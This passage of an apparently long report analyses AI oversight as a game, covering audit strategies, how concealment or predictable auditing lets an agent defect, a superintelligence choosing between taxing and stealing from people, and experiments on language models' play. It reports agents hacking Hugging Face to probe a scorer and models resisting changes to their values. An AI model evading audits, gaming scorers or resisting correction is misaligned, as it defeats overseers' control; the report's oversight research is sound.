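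(1 − s)v + sb

With v = 4.8 and a 5 per cent chance of an unlisted action, this is 4.56 if the worst possible payoff is 0, and −0.44 if it is −100. Limits on losses also restrict how large the payoff error η can be and how far an omitted attribute can fall, but they help only if they are tight enough. Marklund and colleagues assume that no reward falls below −1, which does not rule out the catastrophes they describe, because these can occur with an average reward close to zero.

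### When a far stronger AI would stop short of taking everything

An economic argument suggests that even an AI system that no safeguard can contain might not do its worst. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models a system that gives no weight to human welfare and wants a resource that people own. He uses zinc as his example. The system can pay for the zinc or steal it. According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires three conditions at once:

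- People can't credibly punish theft.
- They can't move their production out of the system's reach.
- The system cares too little about the future.

If people lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, the system expects punishment and buys the zinc instead. If the system is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. A patient system then takes only part of the zinc so that they stay. Even if people have nowhere to go, a patient system prefers taxing them to taking everything, because they would produce less afterward.

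To see how patient it must be, let S be what the system gains by taking everything once, T what it gains from taxation in each period, and R what it can take in each later period after a complete theft. It weights each period's gains by δ, a number below 1, relative to the period before. Taxation is at least as good as theft if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − R)

With S = 100, T = 20 and R = 5, the system needs a δ of at least 0.84 to refrain from stealing. Thompson expects such systems to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. But a system may expect people to replace it. If δ would otherwise be 0.99 and there is a 20 per cent chance of replacement in each period, the effective δ is 0.79, so the system steals.

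Whether the threat of punishment deters theft also depends on how likely people are to detect the theft. Thompson's model does not include undetected theft. Suppose people detect theft with probability d, and that paying for the zinc is worth 10 to the system and being punished is worth −50. By a simple extension of the model, honest trade is at least as good as theft only if d is at least 0.6. A system that is good at concealment could therefore steal even if people were willing to punish it.

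The option of leaving has a similar weakness. In the model, people leave only after the first theft, so they must survive it with enough productive capacity to move. The option also requires that the rivals not collude.

The argument also depends on T being greater than R, which matters as much as the three conditions. If R were 25 in the example, taxation would not be better than theft, however patient the system was. Thompson argues that human output would stay valuable because the system has better uses for its own time than mining zinc. This explains why a busy system might want human labour, but not why it would leave people the land and energy they need if its machines could produce more with them.

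Thompson also considers a system that deals with people only once. They can limit production to what they need to survive, which leaves little to steal. A sufficiently patient system then pays in advance for more zinc, and an impatient one ignores them. This works only if stealing what little they have isn't worth the effort, so it fails if the system wants the land they live on.

Avoiding the worst outcome is also a low standard, since Thompson treats slavery as a form of taxation. And the argument depends on the system wanting what people produce. If the system is patient, both sides prefer taxation to ruin, so their objectives aren't nearly opposed. People who can neither punish the system nor leave can guarantee themselves only the payoff from losing everything. If the system's objectives were nearly opposed to theirs, they could expect at most D more than that, however patient the system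 was.

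## Whether the bounds survive repetition, private information and more players

Thompson's argument depends on people and the AI system meeting repeatedly, whereas the bound of v + D comes from a single encounter between two players. Real oversight runs for many rounds, each side knows things the other doesn't, and there are often several overseers or several AI systems.

### Repeated rounds

Suppose the overseer and the agent play the same game in every round, and each round counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Let d be the spread of a single round. At the scale λ that gives this spread, u + λw stays within a band of width d in every round, so its weighted total stays within a band of width

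d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ)

With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the total spread is 1. If the overseer's payoff in each round runs from 0 to 1, its total runs from 0 to 100, so the spread is still a hundredth of the range. Dividing the total spread by the total weight of the rounds gives an average of d per round.

Repetition doesn't change the guarantee per round. The overseer can play its cautious strategy in every round and average at least v. The agent can hold that average to v by using, in every round, the same mixed strategy that holds the overseer to v in a single round. A plan for all the rounds counts as one strategy, so the earlier limit applies to the repeated game as a whole, and an overseer whose agent best-responds averages at most v + d. In many other games, patient players gain a great deal from repetition because each cooperates for fear of losing the other's cooperation later,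 but nearly opposed players have little cooperation to lose.

Repetition can, however, take the place of a binding announcement. Suppose the overseer in the audit game uses a random draw in each round to decide whether to audit, with probability 0.7, and publishes the draw after the agent has acted. The agent complies as long as the overseer has followed every draw. After any breach, both players return to the one-round equilibrium, which is worth 4.8 to the overseer. When the draw calls for an audit, the overseer could gain 4 by skipping it, but would then lose 0.4 in every later round. It follows the draw if

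0.4γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 4

which holds when γ is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. The overseer then averages 5.2, its commitment value. No equilibrium of the repeated game pays it more, because the agent can secure −4.7 per round and u + w never exceeds 0.5. The arrangement breaks down if both players know which round is the last. The overseer would skip that round's audit, so the agent wouldn't comply in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn.

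The limit applies to the average payoff, so it allows long runs of good results. With γ = 0.99, the overseer could receive its best payoff of 8 in each of the first 37 rounds and 4.8 in every later round without exceeding v + d. A good early record is therefore weak evidence that an agent's objectives aren't nearly opposed to the overseer's.

The derivation also assumes that both players weight the rounds the same way. Suppose a fully hostile agent plays the audit game twice and cares ten times as much about the second round as the first, while the overseer cares equally about both. Each round has a spread of zero, but the two together have a spread of 7.2, because no single λ suits both. The overseer can exploit this by trusting the agent in the first round and committing to a second-round audit rate of 0.65 if the agent complies, or 0.8 if it defects. Complying gives the agent −8 − 39 =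 −47 and defecting gives it 0 − 48 = −48, so it complies. The overseer then gets 8 + 3.9 = 11.9 instead of the 9.6 it could guarantee. An overseer who adds up small spreads from separate tasks should therefore check that the agent's priorities among those tasks match its own.

### Private information

A plan can also specify what to do for each thing a player might learn. For example, an agent might plan to tamper with the records if the backup server is down and comply otherwise. The payoff from a plan is then an average over the possible circumstances, and an average of u + λw can't vary more than u + λw itself does. The limit of v + D therefore still holds if D is calculated over every combination of circumstances and actions. This D may be larger than necessary, because any part of u + λw that depends only on circumstances outside both players' control cancels out when we compare two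 plans.

The agent's private information may include its own objectives. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it faces the nearly opposed agent, with a spread of 1, and a 10 per cent chance that it faces a friendly one, with a spread of 8. The earlier limit holds for each kind of agent with that agent's own spread, so the overseer can expect at most 4.8 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 6.5, which is v plus the average spread. The overseer can average the spreads this way when the agents differ only in what they want. If they also know different things about the world, the overseer has to use the spread of the whole game.

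### What a nearly opposed adviser's advice is worth

Many AI systems only give advice. Suppose an adviser knows something relevant to the overseer's decision and sends a message, and the overseer then acts. Economists call this cheap talk if the message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and the overseer can't verify it. The overseer can guarantee itself whatever it would get by ignoring the message, and the adviser can prevent it from getting more by sending messages unrelated to what it knows. The guarantee v therefore equals the payoff from ignoring the adviser, so advice from an adviser with spread D can raise the overseer's payoff by at most D. This holds in any equilibrium, and also if the overseer commits in advance to a way of responding.

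If the adviser is fully opposed, D is zero, so the advice is worth nothing. Wolitzky (2024) gives the same result in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes on cheap talk, but warns that it doesn't extend to advisers who merely rank the overseer's options in the opposite order.

For example, suppose a minor or serious fault is at one of two sites, with all four combinations equally likely. An inspector can send her whole team to either site or split it between them. Sending the whole team to the right site is worth 10 to her and 0 to the adviser, and sending it to the wrong site reverses these values. A split is worth 9 to each of them if the fault is minor and 1 to each if it is serious. The adviser always ranks the three options in the reverse of her order, and it has no reason to reveal the site. But both prefer a split to a coin flip between the sites if the fault is minor, and the coin flip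 if it is serious. The inspector can therefore believe the adviser about how serious the fault is. With that information she averages 7, compared with 5 if she ignores the adviser. Her spread is about 8.9 on a range of 10, so the two are not nearly opposed.

### Advisers with a small bias

The best-known model of biased advice, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), concerns an adviser who wants almost what the listener wants. The adviser observes a number and the listener chooses an action. In the standard example, the number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants an action equal to the number, the adviser wants one that is higher by a bias b, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and its own ideal.

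Exact reports can't be an equilibrium, because an adviser who expected the listener to believe them would add b to every report. Crawford and Sobel show that the adviser instead reveals, in effect, only which of several intervals contains the number. Kono and Kandori's (2021) *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist but confirms the theorem.

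An adviser whose number falls on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between reporting either one. In the standard example, this makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. With a bias of 0.12, there is room for only two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the formula for the largest possible number of intervals, and *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the listener's average loss:

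1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

where N is the number of intervals. The table applies both formulas:

| Bias (b) | Most intervals possible | Listener's average loss | Share of the loss that advice removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 68% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 | 58% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

These advisers are close to full agreement when b is small. A short calculation shows that the distance from full agreement, C, is at most 4b, so the spread D equals the full range of the listener's payoffs and does not usefully limit what the advice is worth. D stays at the full range however large b becomes, even though the advice is worthless once b reaches 0.25.

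Commitment also helps here, because a listener who could bind herself to follow the adviser's recommendations would lose at most b², where b is the adviser's bias. At a bias of 0.04, that is 0.0016, about an eighth of her loss in the best equilibrium. Without that commitment, she would correct each recommendation downward, and the adviser would exaggerate to compensate.

Repetition can help this listener much more than it helps an overseer with a nearly opposed agent. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies the repeated version of the model and allows only equilibria in which the players would never both prefer to abandon a threatened punishment. It finds that the listener's best payoff falls as the bias grows, but stays above what she would get by ignoring the adviser, even as the bias increases without limit. Both players can gain from cooperating because, as Wolitzky notes, both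 prefer more informative equilibria whatever the bias.

### Players who learn

So far the players have known the game and responded to it correctly. AI systems often learn by trial and error instead, and their learning can become erratic as soon as a game is not exactly zero-sum. In *Beyond Strict Competition* (2023), Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras proved a limit on this erratic behavior for Q-learning, in which each player keeps a running score for each action and chooses high-scoring actions more often. An exploration rate, T, controls how strongly the player favors those actions, and at a high T it chooses almost at random.

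Their result covers networks in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours. They compare such a network with a nearby one in which all the players' payoffs add up to zero. The distance between the two, δ, is the largest difference in what any player gains by changing its own strategy. In the zero-sum network, Q-learning settles at a single point where each player favours its better actions to the degree that its exploration rate dictates. In the original network, the players' strategies end up within a distance of

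Nδ/T

from that point, where N is the number of players and T is the lowest exploration rate among them. The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

The region can be fairly wide even for small δ. With two players, δ = 0.01 and T = 1, a probability that would settle at 50 per cent in the zero-sum game could end up anywhere between about 40 and 60 per cent. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the players' strategies settle. In one experiment, Hussain and colleagues added noise to the payoffs every 50 steps, and the strategies kept moving but stayed near the predicted point. In another, a three-player game was so far from zero-sum that the region included every possible strategy at low exploration rates.

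In the audit game with the nearly opposed agent, both players have the same incentives as in a zero-sum game, so δ = 0 and learning converges. If both players have an exploration rate of 1, the overseer ends up auditing about 70.5 per cent of the time and the agent complies about 51 per cent of the time. Even though learning has converged, the overseer is still exploring, so by this calculation it averages 4.72, a little less than the 4.8 it could guarantee by playing cautiously.

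### Computing equilibria in near-zero-sum games

Luo, Stich and Chatterjee (2025), in *Monotone Near-Zero-Sum Games*, use another measure of closeness to zero-sum to find equilibria quickly. In their games, each player chooses from a continuous range of strategies, and payoffs change smoothly. Their measure, δ, is how quickly the slope of half the sum of the two payoffs can change as the players' strategies change. It is zero whenever the sum changes linearly with the players' choices, however steeply.

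Their δ is therefore very different from the spread. Suppose the agent in the audit game gets an extra 50 for complying and loses 50 for defecting, on top of its hostile payoffs. The sum of the payoffs is linear in the probability that the agent complies, so δ is zero. But this agent always complies, the overseer trusts it and gets 8, and D is 8, the full range. Conversely, a tiny ripple in the payoffs can make δ very large while hardly affecting D. A small δ makes an equilibrium easier to compute but doesn't limit what the overseer receives in it.

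The algorithm replaces the non-zero-sum part of the game with a straight-line approximation at the current pair of strategies and adds a penalty for moving far from it. The result is a zero-sum game, which existing methods can solve approximately. The solution becomes the new starting point, and the process repeats. Luo and colleagues measure cost by how often an algorithm has to calculate the slopes of the payoffs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the costs grow as follows:

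| Type of game | Cost |
|---|---|
| General | L/min(μ, ν) |
| Zero-sum | L/√(μν) |
| Near-zero-sum | L/√(μν) + [L/min(μ, ν)] × min(1, √(δ/(μ + ν))) |

L limits how fast the slopes can change, and μ and ν measure how sharply the payoffs curve in each player's own strategy. With L = 1, μ = 0.0001 and ν = 1, the first two figures are 10,000 and 100. The figure for a near-zero-sum game with δ = 0.0001 is about 200.

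In one experiment, two players, each with 10,000 possible actions, paid each other, and a third party took a small percentage of every payment as a fee. With no fee, the new algorithm needed about 9,100 slope calculations, compared with 93,900 for the better of two standard methods. The new algorithm needed 75,700 at a fee of 0.12 per cent and 113,700 at 0.15 per cent, by which point the standard method was faster.

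Luo and colleagues leave games with more than two players for future work. They explain that these games are harder because payoffs that add up to zero no longer show that any player is opposed to another. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game once it includes a third player who does nothing and receives whatever payoff makes the total zero.

### Several overseers

Suppose an agent tampers with one of two files, and two reviewers can each check one file. They stop the tampering only if both check the tampered file. If they choose a file together by flipping one coin and keep the result secret from the agent, they succeed half the time. If each flips a separate coin, they succeed only a quarter of the time, and no other pair of independent strategies guarantees more.

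The minimax theorem fails for such teams because it requires that each side can use any mixture of its plans. The reviewers can both check the first file or both check the second, but if they randomize between these two plans without a shared coin, they will sometimes check different files.

Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, measure how badly the theorem can fail. Two teams have k members each, everyone on a team receives the same payoff, and the other team receives its negative. Payoffs run from −1 to 1, a range of 2. The gap is the difference between what a team gets by committing second and what it gets by committing first, when members randomise independently. If each member has two actions, the largest possible gap is

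2(1 − 2^(1−k))

This is 0 for single players, 1 for teams of two, 1.5 for teams of three and about 1.996 for teams of ten.

In the game that produces a gap of 1 for teams of two, every member shows heads or tails. A team whose members match beats a team whose members don't, and if neither team matches, they tie. If both match, the agents win when the two teams show the same side, and the overseers win when the two sides differ.

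Suppose the overseers commit first and show heads with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If both agents show heads, the overseers win only if both show tails, which has probability (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). If both agents show tails, the overseers win with probability q₁q₂. These two probabilities can't both exceed a quarter, so the agents can choose a reply that wins at least three quarters of the time. The overseers then average at most 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. If the agents commit first, the overseers can secure 1/2 by the same argument. A team with a secret shared coin would average 0 whichever team committed first.

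A team can be worse off even if only some of its members commit early. Schulman and Vazirani show that, in the version of this game for larger teams, a team loses at least 1/2 on average if two of its members commit before anyone on the other team does, no matter how many members have yet to choose.

Their proof also gives overseers a floor. Let v be what the team could guarantee with a shared coin, and b the worst possible payoff. Independent members with two actions each can still guarantee at least

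b + (v − b)/2^(k−1)

For the two reviewers this is a quarter, which is exactly what they can achieve. Members can't always reach the floor by choosing independently with the same frequencies as in the coordinated plan. If that plan has both reviewers check the first file 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent, independent reviewers with those frequencies would both check the second only 1 per cent of the time. If each instead checks the first at least 67 per cent of the time and the second at least 22 per cent, both will check each file at least about half as often as in the coordinated plan.

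A team can do worse than this floor in equilibrium. If both reviewers always check the first file and the agent always tampers with the second, neither reviewer can improve the outcome by switching alone, and they never stop the tampering. Schulman and Vazirani cite a result by von Stengel and Koller that a team facing a single opponent always has some equilibrium in which it plays its best independent strategy, but the team still has to settle on that equilibrium.

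### Several agents

A single overseer facing several agents can still guarantee v, as long as it calculates v as if the agents could coordinate perfectly. However, its equilibrium payoff can now exceed v + D. Suppose two fully hostile agents can harm the overseer only by defecting together, which reduces its payoff from 10 to 0. The guarantee v is 0 and D is 0 for each agent, but if both comply, neither gains by defecting alone, so the overseer can receive 10 in equilibrium. Relying on that outcome would be unwise, because the agents need only one chance to coordinate.

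If the agents share an objective and can coordinate, they act as one player and the limit applies again. It also holds for overseers who commit to independent strategies. Their best commitment is worth between g and g + D, by the same derivation as before, where g is the most they can guarantee without a shared coin. Applying this to a real team requires knowing whether its overseers can share random draws that the agents can't see, and whether the agents can communicate or agree on a plan in advance. For agents with different objectives or limited means of coordinating, a theorem would have to bound the overseers' payoff in terms of each agent's spread. Schulman and Vazirani leave open the extension to teams that aren't exactly opposed, and which natural conditions would keep the gap small.

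## How people and AI systems behave when interests conflict

The guarantee of v holds whatever the agent does. The upper limit of v + D, the commitment value and every guarantee based on shared objectives hold only if the agent has stable objectives and acts on them. Experiments partly support this assumption. People and language models respond to their own payoffs, but they rarely play the strategies recommended in theory, and some models change their choice when the same options appear in a different order.

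### Caution and equilibrium in the laboratory

Harsanyi expected rational players to use maximin in unprofitable games, where a player's expected payoff in equilibrium is no higher than the payoff maximin guarantees. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, tested this with two games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. The results confirmed doubts that people would play the equilibrium strategy, but maximin didn't predict their choices well either. Neither theory accounted for more than 53 per cent of choices in either game.

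*Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game* describes an experiment in which each player had two actions, as in the audit game. Participants chose their own probabilities, and both the probabilities and the resulting actions differed greatly from equilibrium and from maximin. A quantal response model predicted the average choices well. Such a model assumes that players choose better options more often than worse ones, without always choosing the best, and that they allow for each other's mistakes.

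The standard quantal response formula also describes the strategies Q-learning settles on, so an overseer that errs in this way in the audit game can again average slightly less than its guarantee.

### Experts in the Traveler's Dilemma

In the Traveler's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to name 2, but even game theorists rarely do so. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, asked members of the Game Theory Society to submit a strategy and state what they expected the others to play on average. According to Adam Nash's blog post *The Traveler's Dilemma* (2007), 51 members took part and played for real money. Very few both chose 2 and expected the others to do the same.

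A fifth of the entrants named 100, although a suitable mixture of lower numbers earns more than 100 does, whatever the opponent names. These players either wanted something besides money or made a mistake, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. An overseer who calculated D from the prize money might therefore have used the wrong payoffs for some of them. Becker and colleagues suggest analysing the experiment as a game of incomplete information, in which players are unsure what kind of opponent they face.

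In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca varied each player's bonus and penalty separately. The change in a player's own bonus and penalty explained the whole effect of changing both players' bonuses and penalties together. Raising the other player's bonus and penalty lowered a player's claims only when that player's own bonus and penalty were low.

People in this experiment responded mainly to their own incentives, whereas a player's equilibrium strategy often depends on the opponent's incentives. In the audit game, for example, if an agent behaved like these participants, raising its reward for defecting would probably make it comply less often, although its equilibrium compliance rate would stay the same.

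### Announcing an audit rate to an imperfect agent

An overseer who announces an audit rate relies on the agent to understand the announcement and respond well. Security planners face the same problem when they commit to a pattern of patrols that attackers can observe. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) study how to choose such a commitment when the people responding to it reason imperfectly and have limited information about it. Their Cobra method allows for people's tendency to anchor on a starting guess when they judge probabilities, and for their limited ability to calculate. Later researchers considered it the best method up to then in experiments with human subjects.

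Anchoring can remove all the benefit of commitment. Suppose the agent in the audit game shifts any announced rate a fifth of the way towards 0.5. It then treats a rate of 0.7 as 0.66 and defects. The overseer has to announce 0.75 to make compliance worthwhile, which lowers its payoff from 5.2 to 5.0. If the shift is a third of the way, the overseer has to announce 0.8 and gets only its guarantee of 4.8.

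Errors in calculation have a similar effect. At an audit rate of p, the agent gains 10p − 7 by complying. Suppose that it complies with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s(10p − 7)))

where s measures how closely the agent follows its own interests. The overseer's expected payoffs are then:

| Announced audit rate | Agent always best-responds | Careful agent (s = 10) | Careless agent (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
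| 0.70 | 5.20 if it complies | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| 0.73 | 5.08 | 5.05 | 4.78 |
| 0.77 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.82 |
| 0.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.80 |

The best rate is about 0.73 for the careful agent and 0.77 for the careless one. With the careless agent, the overseer gains almost nothing over caution. Any rate below 0.8 beats caution only if the agent complies more than 60 per cent of the time.

Nguyen, Pita and colleagues describe two competing ways to plan against human adversaries who make errors in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*. Planners can include a model of human decisions, or they can use robust methods that don't model the adversary. Later work found that a behavioural model with enough data could outperform a leading robust method. An overseer with a new AI system has little data at first, so a robust method may be the better starting point.

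### Language models and random choice

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six language models in a game where one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. In units of a base prize, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

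The prize k was 2, 4 or 8. When k is 2, the payoffs in every cell add up to 3, so the players are fully opposed. A short calculation gives the row player a spread of k − 2 and a payoff range of k − 1, so the players are far from opposed when k is 4 or 8. For these values the game is also unprofitable, and each player's cautious strategy differs from its equilibrium strategy, so the experiment tests which of these strategies the models choose.

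When k is 8, a row player should choose Top 50 per cent of the time in equilibrium and 12.5 per cent of the time to be cautious. The six models, which reasoned before answering, followed neither strategy and chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. In an earlier experiment with the same payoff ratios, 96 per cent of people chose Top. An opponent who knew that the row player chose Top this often could always play Right and average at least 1.95, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium.

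The column player should choose Left 12.5 per cent of the time in equilibrium and 50 per cent of the time to be cautious. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose it in 23.1 per cent of replies. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model, chose it in 46.9 per cent, probably because of the order in which the actions were listed rather than caution. Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, and Nemotron picked the first-listed action in 95.5 per cent of its replies as the column player.

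Averages can also hide predictable play in the fully opposed game. When k was 2, another open model, Gemma 4 31B, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as the row player. Because Top was listed first half the time, the model chose it in exactly 50 per cent of replies, which matches the equilibrium, but an opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted every choice.

Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning for k = 4 and k = 8. In all 48 sampled replies from Gemma, Qwen3.8 27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 as the column player, the model worked out the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action.

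In a separate test, Foster told the models to choose an option with a stated probability. Without a random number generator, the three commercial models chose the less likely option in only 6 of 2,880 replies when the probabilities were unequal. In all six models, access to a generator reduced the average error from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0.

This is a serious weakness if the overseer is a language model. An AI overseer told to audit 80 per cent of the time might always audit, which would lower the guarantee from 4.8 to 4. If told to audit 35 per cent of the time, which was enough for an agent that valued payment highly, it might never audit. An agent that noticed could then defect every time and leave the overseer with nothing. The overseer can avoid this by using an external random draw to decide whether to audit each time.

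An overseer benefits when an agent is predictable, but it can't rely on this advantage because the agent may learn to randomise too. When the models had access to a generator in the matching game, Foster could no longer find a clear way to exploit Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. An opponent could still gain about 4 to 14 per cent over its equilibrium payoff against the other four models. Gemma used the generator in 98 per cent of decisions when k was 2, but in only 7 per cent when k was higher.

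### How models play when interests partly coincide

The survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 often missed the best action even in games with two actions per player. In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) tested four open models on all 144 such games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. They specified in advance the action that theory recommends for each game, using maximin where dominance and equilibrium gave no answer. The models chose that action 71 to 89 per cent of the time. Like people, the models did best when each player had an action that was better whatever the other did.

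Three of the four models behaved roughly as if their opponent chose at random. Ferraz and colleagues could detect a model's own incentive in its internal activity, but could not detect its opponent's incentive better than chance. A model that does not account for its opponent's incentives is unlikely to find an equilibrium that depends on them. It may still respond well to an announced audit rate, because it then does not have to predict the overseer's behaviour.

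Evidence on cooperation varies much more between models. In Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 models made 826,990 decisions across 38 games. Affonso reports that they came close to equilibrium in matching games, but those averages might hide the kind of predictable play that Foster found. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, models differed greatly in how often they cooperated, and also in what they did in the last of ten rounds:

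| Model | Overall cooperation | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | At least 99% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | About 56% | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Below 2.7% | Below 2.7% |

People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the final round of a repeated game. An overseer who watched only the first nine rounds could easily have expected Gemini 3 Pro to cooperate in the tenth.

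A model's cooperation rate may not carry over to its successor either. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Cooperation alone doesn't show that a model shares its partner's objectives. Ferraz and colleagues cite work by Meulemans and others in which AI agents cooperated with similar agents in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When an agent considered cooperating, it came to expect that its counterpart would too, so even a selfish agent could have had a reason to cooperate.

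Models may also be slow to adapt when an opponent changes its behaviour. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament with 240 classical strategies, language models did as well as the best of those strategies, or better. But when the researchers replaced an opponent's strategy partway through a game, the models adapted more slowly than people did. An overseer that changes its audit rate without announcing it may therefore wait some time for a model to respond.

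### Measuring what a model prefers

The researchers supplied the payoffs in these experiments. Foster's prompts described earnings in dollars but did not tell the models to maximise them, and no money changed hands. The results therefore show how models respond to stated incentives, while D depends on the model's actual objectives.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure models' own preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, for many pairs and with the options in both orders. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

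Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this formula predicts new answers well, a single utility function can summarise the model's preferences.

The fit improved as models grew larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems have emerged in language models.

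Some of the measured preferences were ones an overseer would not want. For example, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and larger models were more opposed to future changes in their values. Larger models' preferences also resembled one another more closely, which weakens the hope that competition among AI systems will cancel out their biases.

Coherent answers to a questionnaire are weaker evidence than coherent action. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60 per cent of the time. Pooling answers from both orders of the options can also misrepresent a model's preferences, because a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent even though its answers don't depend on the outcomes. Ferraz and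 colleagues also cite a broad evaluation by Bini and others (2026), in which newer or larger models were less rational than others on tasks about preferences but more rational on tasks about beliefs.

### Can an overseer estimate the spread?

An overseer could use the same method to estimate D by asking a model to compare the outcomes of an oversight game. A ranking alone isn't enough, because agents that rank the audit game's four outcomes in the exact reverse of the overseer's order can have any spread from 0 to almost 6, on a range of 8.

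Questions about gambles can narrow this down. Suppose the overseer lets the agent choose between a guaranteed outcome of audited compliance and a gamble that yields either the agent's best outcome, trusted defection, or its worst, trusted compliance. The nearly opposed agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 57 per cent chance of yielding the best outcome. If the guaranteed outcome is audited defection instead, it is indifferent at 14 per cent. A fully hostile agent is indifferent at 50 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second.

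These differences are small enough for measurement error to matter. If the true value of D is 1 and each figure for the nearly opposed agent could be wrong by five percentage points, the estimate of D could fall between about 0.5 and 1.5, which would put the upper limit of v + D between 5.3 and 6.3. The order of the options alone can distort a model's choices by far more than five points. When Gemma had to answer immediately in Foster's game, it chose the first-listed action 78 per cent of the time.

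Asking more questions can reduce random error, but a single outcome that the overseer never asks about can still determine D, and the model may still have a reason to appear friendly.

### What one incident shows about motive

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work, not to steal the answers. METR did not examine whether this behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

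If METR is right about the motive, the harm to Hugging Face was a side effect of trying to get a good score, which fits a self-interested agent better than one that values harm for its own sake. An agent that wants a good score probably shares some preferences with its overseer, since both would prefer an honest success to a failed task. The incident shows that an agent can do serious harm without being hostile, but it can't establish an upper limit on D or rule out hostility elsewhere, because it reveals the agents' choices in only a few situations.

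### An experiment that could settle the question

Before METR published its findings, it had called for independent investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. To test whether a model has stable objectives, researchers could estimate its payoffs from its choices among outcomes and gambles, then predict how its behaviour will change with the audit rate. They would next announce several different rates during realistic work, choose the audits at random and compare the model's behaviour with the predictions. In the audit game, different objectives lead to different patterns:

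| Agent | Audit rate 0.65 | Audit rate 0.75 | Audit rate 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully hostile | Defects | Defects | Complies |
| Nearly opposed | Defects | Complies | Complies |
| Friendly | Complies | Defects | Defects |

The friendly agent defects at the higher rates because the overseer gains more from an audited defection than from audited compliance. If the model's choices depend mainly on the wording or order of the options, researchers can't treat the estimated payoffs as stable objectives.

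The predictions should also hold for outcomes that the researchers did not use to estimate the payoffs, and the model must be unable to tell the test from ordinary work. Detecting rare defections would take many trials. If a model complied in all 300 runs at a given audit rate, its defection rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment for each new version of the model, given how much cooperation changed between the generations that Affonso tested.
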